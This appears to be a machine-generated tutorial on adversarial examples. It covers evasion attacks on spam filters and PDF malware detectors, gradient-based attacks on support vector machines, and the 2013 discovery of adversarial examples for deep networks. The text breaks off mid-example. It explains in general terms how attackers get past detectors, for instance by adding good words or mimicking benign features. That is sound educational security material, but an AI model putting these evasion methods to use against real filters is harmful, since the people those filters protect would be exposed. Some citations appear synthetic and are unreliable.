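# Small-perturbation adversarial attacks on deep image classifiers, and how they differ from attacks on classical models

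## Classifiers, confidence and distance between images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, although its true class stays the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that deep neural networks, by then the leading image classifiers, mislabel pictures after changes that people can hardly see. The researchers found such a change for every image they tried.

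Security researchers had been working on similar attacks against spam filters and other detectors since 2004. They call these evasion attacks, meaning that the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Both lines of work use the same elementary mathematics.

### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Common formats store each brightness value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The smallest step an 8-bit file can record is then 1/255, about 0.004. Reading a grey-scale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels row by row gives a vector $x$ with $hw$ entries. A colour image gives $3hw$ entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

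The vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The perturbation, $\delta$, is the altered image minus the original, so it is an arrow from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Every entry of $x+\delta$ must lie between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

A classifier is a function from such vectors to a fixed list of labels. A neural network usually computes it in two stages. The first produces a raw score for each class, the logit. The second, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for the logits, $F(x)$ for the probabilities and $C(x)$ for the label, which is simply the class with the highest probability:

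$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}, \qquad C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i .$$

Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats, dogs and ships, and its logits for one picture are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling all three logits leaves the label as "cat" but raises its probability to 87%.

Confidence is the probability that a model's output assigns to the label it chooses, 67% in the first case. Softmax turns any logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, so a model can have 67% confidence in its labels without necessarily being right 67% of the time.

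The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For a softmax classifier, these are the inputs where the two highest logits are equal. The two classes then have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%. An image that has only just crossed the boundary is therefore misclassified with at most about 50% confidence, and with ten or a thousand classes the confidence may be much lower. To produce a confident misclassification, an attacker has to move the image further past the boundary.

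Detectors with only two classes often need just one score. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reissued online in 2017) uses a discriminant function $g(x)$ that is negative for legitimate files and positive for malicious ones, so the boundary is at $g(x)=0$. In that paper, a sample "misclassified with high confidence" is one whose score is far on the wrong side of zero. Some models need a further fitting step to convert that score into a probability.

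### Two gradients

The loss measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is 0.41 if the correct label is cat and 2.41 if it is ship.

Training and attacking both work on this number, from opposite ends. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, put the two problems in the same form. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\Delta$ for the perturbations that the rules allow, they are

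$$\text{training:}\ \min_\theta\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack:}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

In training, the images stay fixed and the parameters move. The gradient that guides them lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little, averaged over many images. In an attack the parameters stay fixed and one image moves. The input gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each pixel value, and as a direction in input space it is the one in which the loss rises fastest. (One can take the input gradient of a score such as $g(x)$ in the same way.)

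The training gradient and the input gradient differ greatly in size. AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest drew wide attention to deep learning, has about 60 million parameters, so its training gradient has about 60 million entries. Its input gradient has one entry per value in the picture, or roughly 150,000. Backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards through a network's layers by the chain rule, computes both gradients, so anyone with the software to train a network can also find out in which direction to change each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation computes the input gradient efficiently.

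A gradient gives the steepest direction only for a very small step. After a larger step, the steepest direction may be different.

### Families of models

The classical models in this literature are linear classifiers, naive Bayes filters, support vector machines, shallow radial-basis networks, nearest-neighbour rules and decision trees.

A linear classifier computes $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results to a constant. Its input gradient is the weight vector $w$ at every point, so the best direction of attack does not depend on the image. A naive Bayes spam filter, which combines separate evidence from each word, is usually a linear classifier when its probabilities are expressed as logarithms.

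A kernel support vector machine scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples $x_i$:

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i) + b,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the example's class, $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight and the kernel $k$ measures similarity. With the radial-basis kernel, $k(x,x_i)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2)$, similarity fades quickly with distance. The boundary can then curve, and the input gradient differs from place to place. Biggio and colleagues derive it: each stored example contributes an arrow along the line between itself and the input, and the nearby examples dominate unless they are so close that the arrow itself is short.

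A shallow radial-basis network treats the same bell-shaped response as a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues give the form $p(y=1\mid x)=\exp\left((x-\mu)^\top\beta\,(x-\mu)\right)$, where $\mu$ is a centre and $\beta$ must be negative definite for the probability to peak at $\mu$ and fall away from it. Such a model can assign the class high probability only near $\mu$. A linear model's score, by contrast, keeps growing as the input moves further along $w$.

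A deep network stacks many layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the network consists of linear pieces joined together. A convolutional network such as AlexNet also slides the same small filters across the whole image. Biggio and colleagues also attacked networks with one hidden layer, which fall between classical models and deep networks. Their networks ended in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the output $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, so the input gradient contains the factor $g(x)(1-g(x))$. That factor is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1, which can leave an attacker with almost no gradient to follow.

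Decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules change their answers in jumps and have no useful input gradient, but attackers can still target them. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in their survey, *Wild Patterns*, that an attacker can build the altered input against a smooth stand-in model and then try it on the tree.

### Three collections of images

Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets. MNIST contains grey-scale images of digits handwritten by American census employees and high-school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, and the training set has 60,000 images. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the images as essentially binary, with each pixel roughly "ink" or "no ink". People can still read the digits easily after changes that would spoil a photograph.

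CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image has 3,072 values, three for each pixel.

ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories. Its annual contest used 1,000 classes, as do most attack papers. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 values.

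### How large is a perturbation?

Nearly all of this research measures perturbations with one family of formulas, the $p$-norms:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the total change summed over all values, the L1 norm. With $p=2$ it is ordinary Euclidean length, the L2 norm. As $p$ grows without limit the largest entry swamps the rest, and what remains is the L-infinity norm, the biggest change to any single value. Some papers also count how many pixels changed at all and call that count L0. Szegedy and colleagues reported a fifth quantity, the root-mean-square or RMS distortion, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels:

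$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}} .$$

Suppose 196 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, a quarter of them, each change by 0.1. The change has an L1 norm of $196 \times 0.1 = 19.6$, an L2 norm of $\sqrt{196 \times 0.01} = 1.4$ and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. The RMS distortion is $1.4/\sqrt{784} = 1.4/28 = 0.05$. These figures are in the middle row of the table, and the other two rows show the same total change distributed differently.

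| Change to an MNIST image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels by 0.98 | 19.6 | 4.38 | 0.98 | 0.157 |
| 196 pixels by 0.1 | 19.6 | 1.40 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 784 pixels by 0.025 | 19.6 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The three perturbations are equally large in L1, but the first is almost forty times the size of the last in L-infinity. A claim that an attack needs only a "small" change therefore means little unless we know which norm it uses. The L1 total of 19.6 is realistic. Biggio and colleagues allowed their attack on MNIST digits an L1 change of 5000/255, which rounds to 19.6.

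Biggio and Roli write that limits on L2 or L-infinity normally lead to slight changes in all the pixels, which look like faint blurring, while a limit on L1 leads to large changes in a few, which look like grains of salt and pepper. The usual attacks do produce these patterns, but an L1 limit does not require large changes. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 limit and also capped the change to each individual value. They ran three attacks on ordinarily trained models, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. The large changes seem to result more from how the attacks search than from any need for them.

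Distortion figures from different papers can be misleading to compare if the images differ in size or pixel scale. The L2 norm grows with the number of pixels, but the root-mean-square (RMS) figure does not, because it divides by $\sqrt{n}$. Carlini and Wagner's passing description of the L2 norm as "root-mean-square" is therefore loose. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an RMS distortion of 0.01 on any dataset, but an L2 norm of 0.28 on MNIST, 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 3.88 on ImageNet. The same perturbation has an L2 norm 255 times larger if the pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which is why many authors write their limits as fractions such as 3/255. None of these numbers measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge for the norms they use.

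### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) writes the condition for an untargeted attack as $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ and for a targeted attack as $f(x+\delta)=y_{\text{tgt}}$, where $f$ is the classifier and both attacks are limited by $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$. The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label, and the targeted attacker can instead lower the loss for the chosen one.

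A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, and its difficulty depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. On ImageNet they estimate the last two from 100 sampled classes, because trying all thousand would take too long. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong class. In an older usage from the security literature, "targeted" describes attacks on particular samples or users. Biggio and Roli avoid the ambiguity by writing "error-specific" for targeted attacks and "error-generic" for untargeted ones.

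Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. NIST makes this strong assumption to test a system against the worst case. Papers often assume somewhat less. *VoteAlign* (2026), a study of methods for detecting adversarial images, gives its attacker the architecture, parameters and input gradients of a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. The attacker optimises the images only to fool that classifier, and the detectors then score the finished images. "White-box" there describes access to one component of the defence, so it is worth checking what the term covers in each paper.

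At the other end, NIST's black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Biggio and colleagues had earlier distinguished perfect knowledge from limited knowledge. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows what features the classifier uses and what type of model it is, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects similar data, labels it by querying the target where she can, and trains a surrogate model on it. She then uses the surrogate's gradients to construct an input that she hopes will also fool the target.

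Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever knows nothing about the classifier. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and if it classifies animals, she can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

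## Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and support vector machines

Spammers could guess that a spam filter classified messages by their words, even if they couldn't see inside it. By 2004 they were breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation and padding their messages with words that mostly occur in ordinary mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this practice into a mathematical problem, and Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning from that paper.

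### Good words

The filter that Dalvi and colleagues attacked was naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. It adds up evidence word by word:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}.$$

Each term in the sum is a weight, positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Every change to the message costs the spammer something, so the spammer looks for the least expensive set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If that set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer does not change the message.

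An example spam filter, with invented weights, blocks any message that scores above 0. Every message starts at −1. A spam message containing "pills" (+2.5), "cheap" (+1.5) and "offer" (+1) scores 4. The spammer can lower the score by adding "conference" (−2.2), "syllabus" (−1.4), "thanks" (−0.9), "tomorrow" (−0.4) and "lunch" (−0.2).

| Words added | Score, heaviest words first | Score, lightest words first |
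|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

A spammer who adds the words with the largest weights first gets past the filter after three additions instead of five. In a linear model, a word contributes the same amount whatever else the message contains, so the spammer can rank the words once and add them in that order.

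Disguising a bad word can lower the score even more. Writing "p1lls" instead of "pills" removes 2.5 if the filter has never seen that spelling, and adding "conference" then brings the score to −0.7, with only two changes. But some customers may not recognise the product. Suppose the spammer reckons that disguising "pills" does as much harm as adding three words. The disguise then lowers the score by only 2.5/3, or 0.83, per unit of harm. Each of the three best good words does better than that, so the spammer should add those and leave "pills" as it is. When some changes do more harm than others, working down a ranked list does not always find the least harmful combination. Dalvi and colleagues show that finding it exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, and they solve it approximately with dynamic programming.

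"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) reports a test of the attack on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Before the attack, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A second filter, which predicted the spammer's changes and corrected for them, missed 93 under the word-adding attack, but it was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy.

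Real spammers do not know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* tests how well spammers can do without them. It attacks a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter is a list of weights and a threshold, but the two learn their weights differently. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Words that were common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better. With the best list of such words for each filter, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got half past the maximum-entropy filter.

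An attacker who can send test messages does better still. Lowd and Meek start with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and change the first towards the second a word at a time until it is just barely classified as spam. They then add each dictionary word to this message in turn. Any word that gets the message accepted must be a good word, meaning one with a negative weight. After 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, the attacker needed to add 59 words to evade naive Bayes and 20 to evade maximum entropy. A longer procedure, which also ranks the good words by weight, reduced these numbers to 29 and 9 but took more than 60,000 test messages.

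Without an attack, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter, but an attacker needed fewer words to get past it because it relied on some very large negative weights. According to Biggio and Roli, defenders were trying before 2010 to train linear filters with more even weights, so that an attacker would have to change more words. Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally, at least until the spammer found new words.

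In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined the attacker's aim in general terms. Let $x^a$ be the message the spammer would most like to send, and let $a_i$ be the cost of changing feature $i$. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i - x_i^a\rvert \quad\text{such that the filter accepts } x .$$

The sum is an L1 distance in which each feature has its own cost. The attack is a minimum-distance attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and it came eight years before Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest such change to a photograph. For a linear classifier with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost by changing only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, and can find that change with a manageable number of queries. For yes-or-no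 features of equal cost, such as whether a word is present, their algorithm finds a change that costs at most twice the minimum.

### The hope that curved boundaries would hold

These attacks all rely on weights that stay the same from one message to the next. In a nonlinear model, the effect of adding a feature depends on the rest of the input, and many researchers came to think such models would be harder to evade. The best-known evidence came from *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013).

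A PDF file is a tree of objects, and Šrndić and Laskov's detector recorded which of 6,087 paths through that tree were present in a file. Paths such as /Names/JavaScript are typical of malware. Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker could add content to a malicious file but could not safely remove any. Under that assumption, a decision tree was trivial to evade. The attacker follows the malicious file through the decision tree, finds a test where one extra path would send the file to a "benign" leaf, and adds that path to the file. They did this to a real malicious file and advised against using decision trees for security at all.

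They tried a mimicry attack on support vector machines. They trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, picked the benign file that the model classified most confidently as benign, and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious test files. The linear machine's accuracy fell to about 50%. Since half of the test files were benign and unaltered, this probably means that nearly all the malware got through, although the paper also describes it as a 50% success rate. The attack had almost no effect on the machine with a radial-basis kernel, which missed 28 malicious files before the attack and 30 after it. The paper gives the increase as 0.025%, a figure that Biggio and Roli quote, but two files in 5,000 is 0.04%.

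Šrndić and Laskov called this the strongest mimicry attack conceivable. They had no rigorous explanation for the result, but suggested that the kernel's nonlinear transformation hid the important features and was hard to invert.

The test was a poor guide to what an attacker could do. Copying in a benign file's features works well against a linear model, where every benign feature lowers the score by a fixed amount. Against a radial-basis model, some of those additions may help and others may do nothing or even hurt the attack, but the test didn't check which ones helped. Biggio and Roli also argue that the attack suited linear classifiers, and that surviving it is weak evidence of how a model would fare against an attack designed for that model.

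Later work supports them. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked the same radial-basis detector, by then called Hidost, with a genetic search. Their program made random edits to a malicious PDF, kept the most promising variants and repeated the process, with access only to the detector's score. It found a working evasion for all 500 malware samples in the study. This does not strictly contradict the 2013 result, because the program was not limited to adding content, but it means that the figures of 28 and 30 can no longer be taken as evidence that the detector was safe.

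Šrndić and Laskov later attacked PDFrate, a detector running online, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. PDFrate is also nonlinear, since it is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Knowing only some of its features, they lowered the median score of 100 malicious files from almost 100% to about 33%. When they also knew the model type and had its training data, the median fell to about 28%. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, had meanwhile defeated several detectors based on PDF structure with a different technique, which they named reverse mimicry.

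### Following the gradient

Biggio and Roli recall that reading the claim about the radial-basis machine prompted them to ask how one would attack a nonlinear model. They chose to use the input gradient because it can be computed without inverting the kernel's transformation. Earlier evasion methods had covered only linear classifiers and some nonlinear ones with a convex region on one side of the boundary. The method Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 works on any classifier whose score has a usable gradient.

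Let $x^0$ be the original malicious sample, for which the discriminant function $g$ is positive. The attacker solves

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\ g(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures how much she has changed and $d_{\max}$ is the most she can afford to change. This reverses the roles in Lowd and Meek's problem. They fixed the label and minimised the cost, while Biggio and colleagues fix the cost and push the score as low as it will go, because a defender could catch a sample that had only just crossed the boundary by moving the threshold a little.

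The gradients for the models they attacked are as follows, with $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function and $s_k$ for the output of hidden unit $k$:

| Model | Score $g(x)$ | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $w\cdot x+b$ | $w$ |
| Support vector machine, radial-basis kernel | $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b$ | $-2\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}(x-x_i)$ |
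| One-hidden-layer network | $\sigma\left(\sum_k w_k s_k+b\right)$, with $s_k=\sigma(v_k\cdot x+b_k)$ | $g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\, s_k(1-s_k)\,v_k$ |

The algorithm starts at $x^0$ and takes a short step of fixed length against the gradient. If the step goes beyond $d_{\max}$, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It then computes the gradient again at the new point and continues until the objective stops improving. On a linear model the direction is always $w$, so the method reduces to the spammer's ranked list. (Features such as word counts take only whole values, so there the algorithm picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient.)

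An attack that only follows the gradient of $g$ can fail because almost nothing constrains $g$ in regions of the input space without training examples. The score may be flat there, so the attack can get stuck while the score is still positive. An attack that uses a surrogate can also fail because, in such a region, the surrogate's score may be negative while the target's is not.

Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the attack for staying near known legitimate samples:

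$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=-1} k\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right), \qquad k\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)=e^{-d(x,x_i)/h}.$$

The sum is a kernel density estimate over $n$ samples that the classifier labels legitimate. It is large where these samples are crowded together and close to zero far from all of them. The bandwidth $h$ sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the density relative to the score. When $\lambda=0$, density has no effect on the attack. The extra term is called the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

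This approach makes the path to a low score less direct, so the attacker may need more changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that she may also pass over an empty region where the classifier would have accepted her file. If changes are tightly limited, she could therefore fail to evade the classifier.

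### A thousand PDF files

For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDFs from a public malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They split these randomly into training and test sets of 500 files each and averaged the results over five splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that label the objects in a file, with each count capped at 100. An attacker can easily add objects by appending a new version to a PDF, but deleting them is likely to corrupt the file. The attack could therefore only raise counts, and $d_{\max}$ was the number of keywords it could add, from 0 to 50.

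Any detector can catch more malware by raising more false alarms. To compare models fairly, the researchers fixed the false positive rate at 0.5%, or one benign file in 200, and measured how much malware each model missed.

An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded the linear support vector machine after adding only 5 to 10 keywords. In most cases the attack simply kept adding the same one, /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. The machine with a radial-basis kernel held out somewhat longer, but its miss rate also climbed as the attacker added keywords. The mimicry term made the attack on the linear machine less efficient, as one would expect when the straight path already works. It clearly helped against one of the radial-basis machines, where plain descent had been getting stuck. (The one-hidden-layer networks seemed to resist plain descent too, but the mimicry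 term overcame much of that resistance.)

In these runs $\lambda$ was 500, $h$ was 10, and the density estimate used at most the 50 nearest legitimate files. When it used all 50 ($n = 50$), $\lambda/(nh)$ was 1, so the density term's influence was on roughly the same scale as the classifier's score. With a much smaller $\lambda$, the term would have had almost no effect.

The attacker with limited knowledge trained her surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and labelled them by querying the target. She did only slightly worse than the attacker with full knowledge. Using the files' true labels gave similar results because the target classified nearly all of them correctly.

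This small experiment did not repeat Šrndić and Laskov's test, because it used keyword counts instead of their structural paths. It did keep their rule that an attacker may only add content, and a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel still failed under that rule.

### A 3 that passes for a 7

The same paper includes a small demonstration on images. Biggio and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the model classified it as a 7. Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, and the attack ran for 500 steps, reaching its limit of 5,000 grey levels.

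Without the mimicry term, the altered image looked only faintly like a 7, yet the model reliably classified it as a 7. With $\lambda$ set to 10, the image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. (The caption in the 2013 paper gives $\lambda=0$ for both cases, an error that Biggio and colleagues corrected in their 2014 chapter.) The second image is a doubtful adversarial example, because a person might reasonably read it as a 7 too.

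The 2013 paper specifies that the model in this demonstration was a support vector machine "with the linear kernel", and the 2014 chapter confirms it. Biggio and Roli's later survey mistakenly describes the result as the first adversarial examples on MNIST "against nonlinear learning algorithms". The 2013 paper's successful attacks on nonlinear models used PDF files. The digit example shows what a gradient attack does to an image when the gradient is the same everywhere, so it is not evidence about curved boundaries or deep networks.

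### Readable spam and working malware

These researchers limited how much the attacker could change a message or file because a heavily altered one might no longer do its job. They did not require the changes to be imperceptible. Dalvi and colleagues reason that a spammer will not change a message so much that it stops selling the product. In Lowd and Meek's cost function, the ideal message is the one with the best sales pitch, and the function would penalize removing the product's name more than removing most other words. A spammer does not care that readers can see a paragraph of conference announcements at the bottom of an advertisement.

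For malware, the corresponding limit is that the exploit must still run. Distance matters too, but for practical reasons. Biggio and colleagues note that a larger PDF takes longer to transmit and so infects fewer machines. The experiments varied in how well they ensured that the exploit would still run. The two 2013 studies allowed attackers only to add content, and assumed that the altered files would still work. Šrndić and Laskov later inserted dummy content into real files, in places that PDF readers skip. Xu and colleagues tested whether the altered files still behaved maliciously and discarded those that did not, so their study provides the strongest evidence that malware can evade detection and still work.

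Spammers also attacked image analysis. Around 2005 they began to put their text inside pictures, where word filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and the spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. Biggio and Roli compare the result to CAPTCHAs, the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out bots. Anyone who opened such an email could see the noise, but the advertisement worked as long as they could still read the words.

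## The 2013 attack on deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what a deep network learns, not how to evade a detector. None of the 13 works they cite is about spam, malware or security. Biggio and Roli describe the work on deep networks as an independent rediscovery of effects that security researchers already knew.

### How the examples came to light

In an undated interview with Scale AI, the Google researcher Christian Szegedy recalls that he found the adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. He and his manager had discussed a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he says he was too lazy to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba, of New York University, suggested a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Some of the other contributors decided that their own material was not interesting enough, so adversarial examples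 took up most of the paper. Szegedy and colleagues posted it online on 21 December 2013, with the old title as a section heading.

The 2011 date comes from Szegedy's memory. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. His earliest written record of the work is an e-mail from 2012. AlexNet also dates from 2012, so if Szegedy is right about the year, he must have found the first examples on another network.

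The only account of what Szegedy was doing at the time is second-hand, from *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), a set of notes on a Stanford lecture by Goodfellow. According to the notes, Szegedy wanted to understand how his image classifier worked. He took a picture of one object and followed the gradient to change it, step by step, until the network classified it as another object. Presumably he expected the picture to acquire visible features of the new object, which would have shown which features the network relied on. Instead, the classification changed while the picture looked the same, which at first seemed to be a bug.

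The first half of the published paper also concerns what networks represent, and tests whether single units stand for recognisable things. Szegedy and colleagues picked out the images that most strongly activated one unit of AlexNet, and then the images that scored highest on a random mixture of units. Both methods produced groups that a person could name, such as white flowers for one unit and white dogs for one random mixture. The researchers concluded that the information lies in the whole pattern of activity and not in individual units. But a unit's top images reveal little about how the network behaves on other inputs, which is the subject of the paper's second half.

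The paper's main result is that deep networks lack a kind of smoothness that many kernel methods depend on, including the radial-basis machines of the previous section. If a network with this smoothness recognises a bus in a photograph, it also recognises the bus in every image within some small distance of that photograph. Most people in the field would have assumed that deep networks behave this way before the researchers tested it, because a very small change to a photograph does not turn a bus into a bird.

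The timing made the result more surprising. Goodfellow points out that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that one more drew little interest. Bizarre mistakes became worth studying only once networks began to match people on some benchmarks.

### The closest image with the wrong label

Szegedy and colleagues write $r$ for the perturbation and $l$ for the wrong label they want. For an image $x$ with $m$ values and a classifier $f$, the problem is

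$$\min_r\ \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \quad\text{and}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The first condition requires the network to give the chosen label, and the second keeps the image valid. The solution is the closest image to $x$ that the network labels $l$, or any one of them if several are equally close. This is a targeted, minimum-distance attack. It has the same form as the problem Lowd and Meek posed for spam, with Euclidean length in place of a sum of per-word costs. The attack does not favor confident predictions, because the first condition holds as soon as $l$ is narrowly ahead of the other labels, and moving further would only make $r$ longer.

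For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|g(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_2$, and the shortest path runs along the weight vector $w$. There is no such formula for a deep network, and the condition $f(x+r)=l$ is hard to search with. The label is constant over whole regions and then jumps, so at almost every point it provides no information about which direction to move. The region labelled $l$ can also have a complicated shape or consist of several separate pieces.

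Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a term that varies smoothly:

$$\min_r\ c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The loss is the one used in training, except that it now measures how far the network is from giving the wrong label $l$. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the length of $r$ is penalized. A high $c$ keeps the best $r$ short, possibly too short to change the label, while lowering $c$ allows a longer $r$ that reduces the loss further. At the best $r$, a slight increase in length would lower the loss at a rate of exactly $c$ per unit of length, unless the edge of the valid range constrains $r$.

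Later descriptions of the method differ on whether to square the length in the penalty. Carlini and Wagner and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) square it, while another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), leaves it unsquared, as in the original. Squaring changes which values of $c$ work. It also gives the penalty a gradient at $r=0$, where the unsquared length has none, which makes the problem easier for a gradient-based solver.

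### What the solver does

The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose method for minimising smooth functions of many variables. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

A gradient indicates which way is downhill but not how far to go. Newton's method works out the distance using second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the table of second derivatives would have 150,528 rows and as many columns, or about 22.7 billion entries. L-BFGS avoids building this table by estimating the curvature from its last few steps and the change in the gradient over each one. With ten steps in memory, it stores about 3 million numbers.

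A standard version with box constraints goes through this cycle:

1. Run the network forwards on the current image to get the loss, and backwards to get the gradient for every pixel value. Add the gradient of the distance term.
2. Follow the downhill direction, stopping any value that reaches 0 or 1. This identifies the values to hold at their limits for now.
3. For all the other values, use the stored steps to estimate where the lowest point lies.
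4. Move towards that point, and take a shorter step if the objective has not fallen enough.
5. Add the new step to the record, drop the oldest one and start again. Stop when no permitted move lowers the objective by a worthwhile amount.

This produces a good $r$, possibly the best, for one value of $c$. The attacker then checks whether the label has changed, picks another $c$ and repeats the process. Szegedy and colleagues call this search over $c$ a line search. Carlini and Wagner suggest bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a value of $c$ that works and one that does not.

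### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an "image" with only two values, $x=(0.2,\,0.3)$, and a linear classifier with the score

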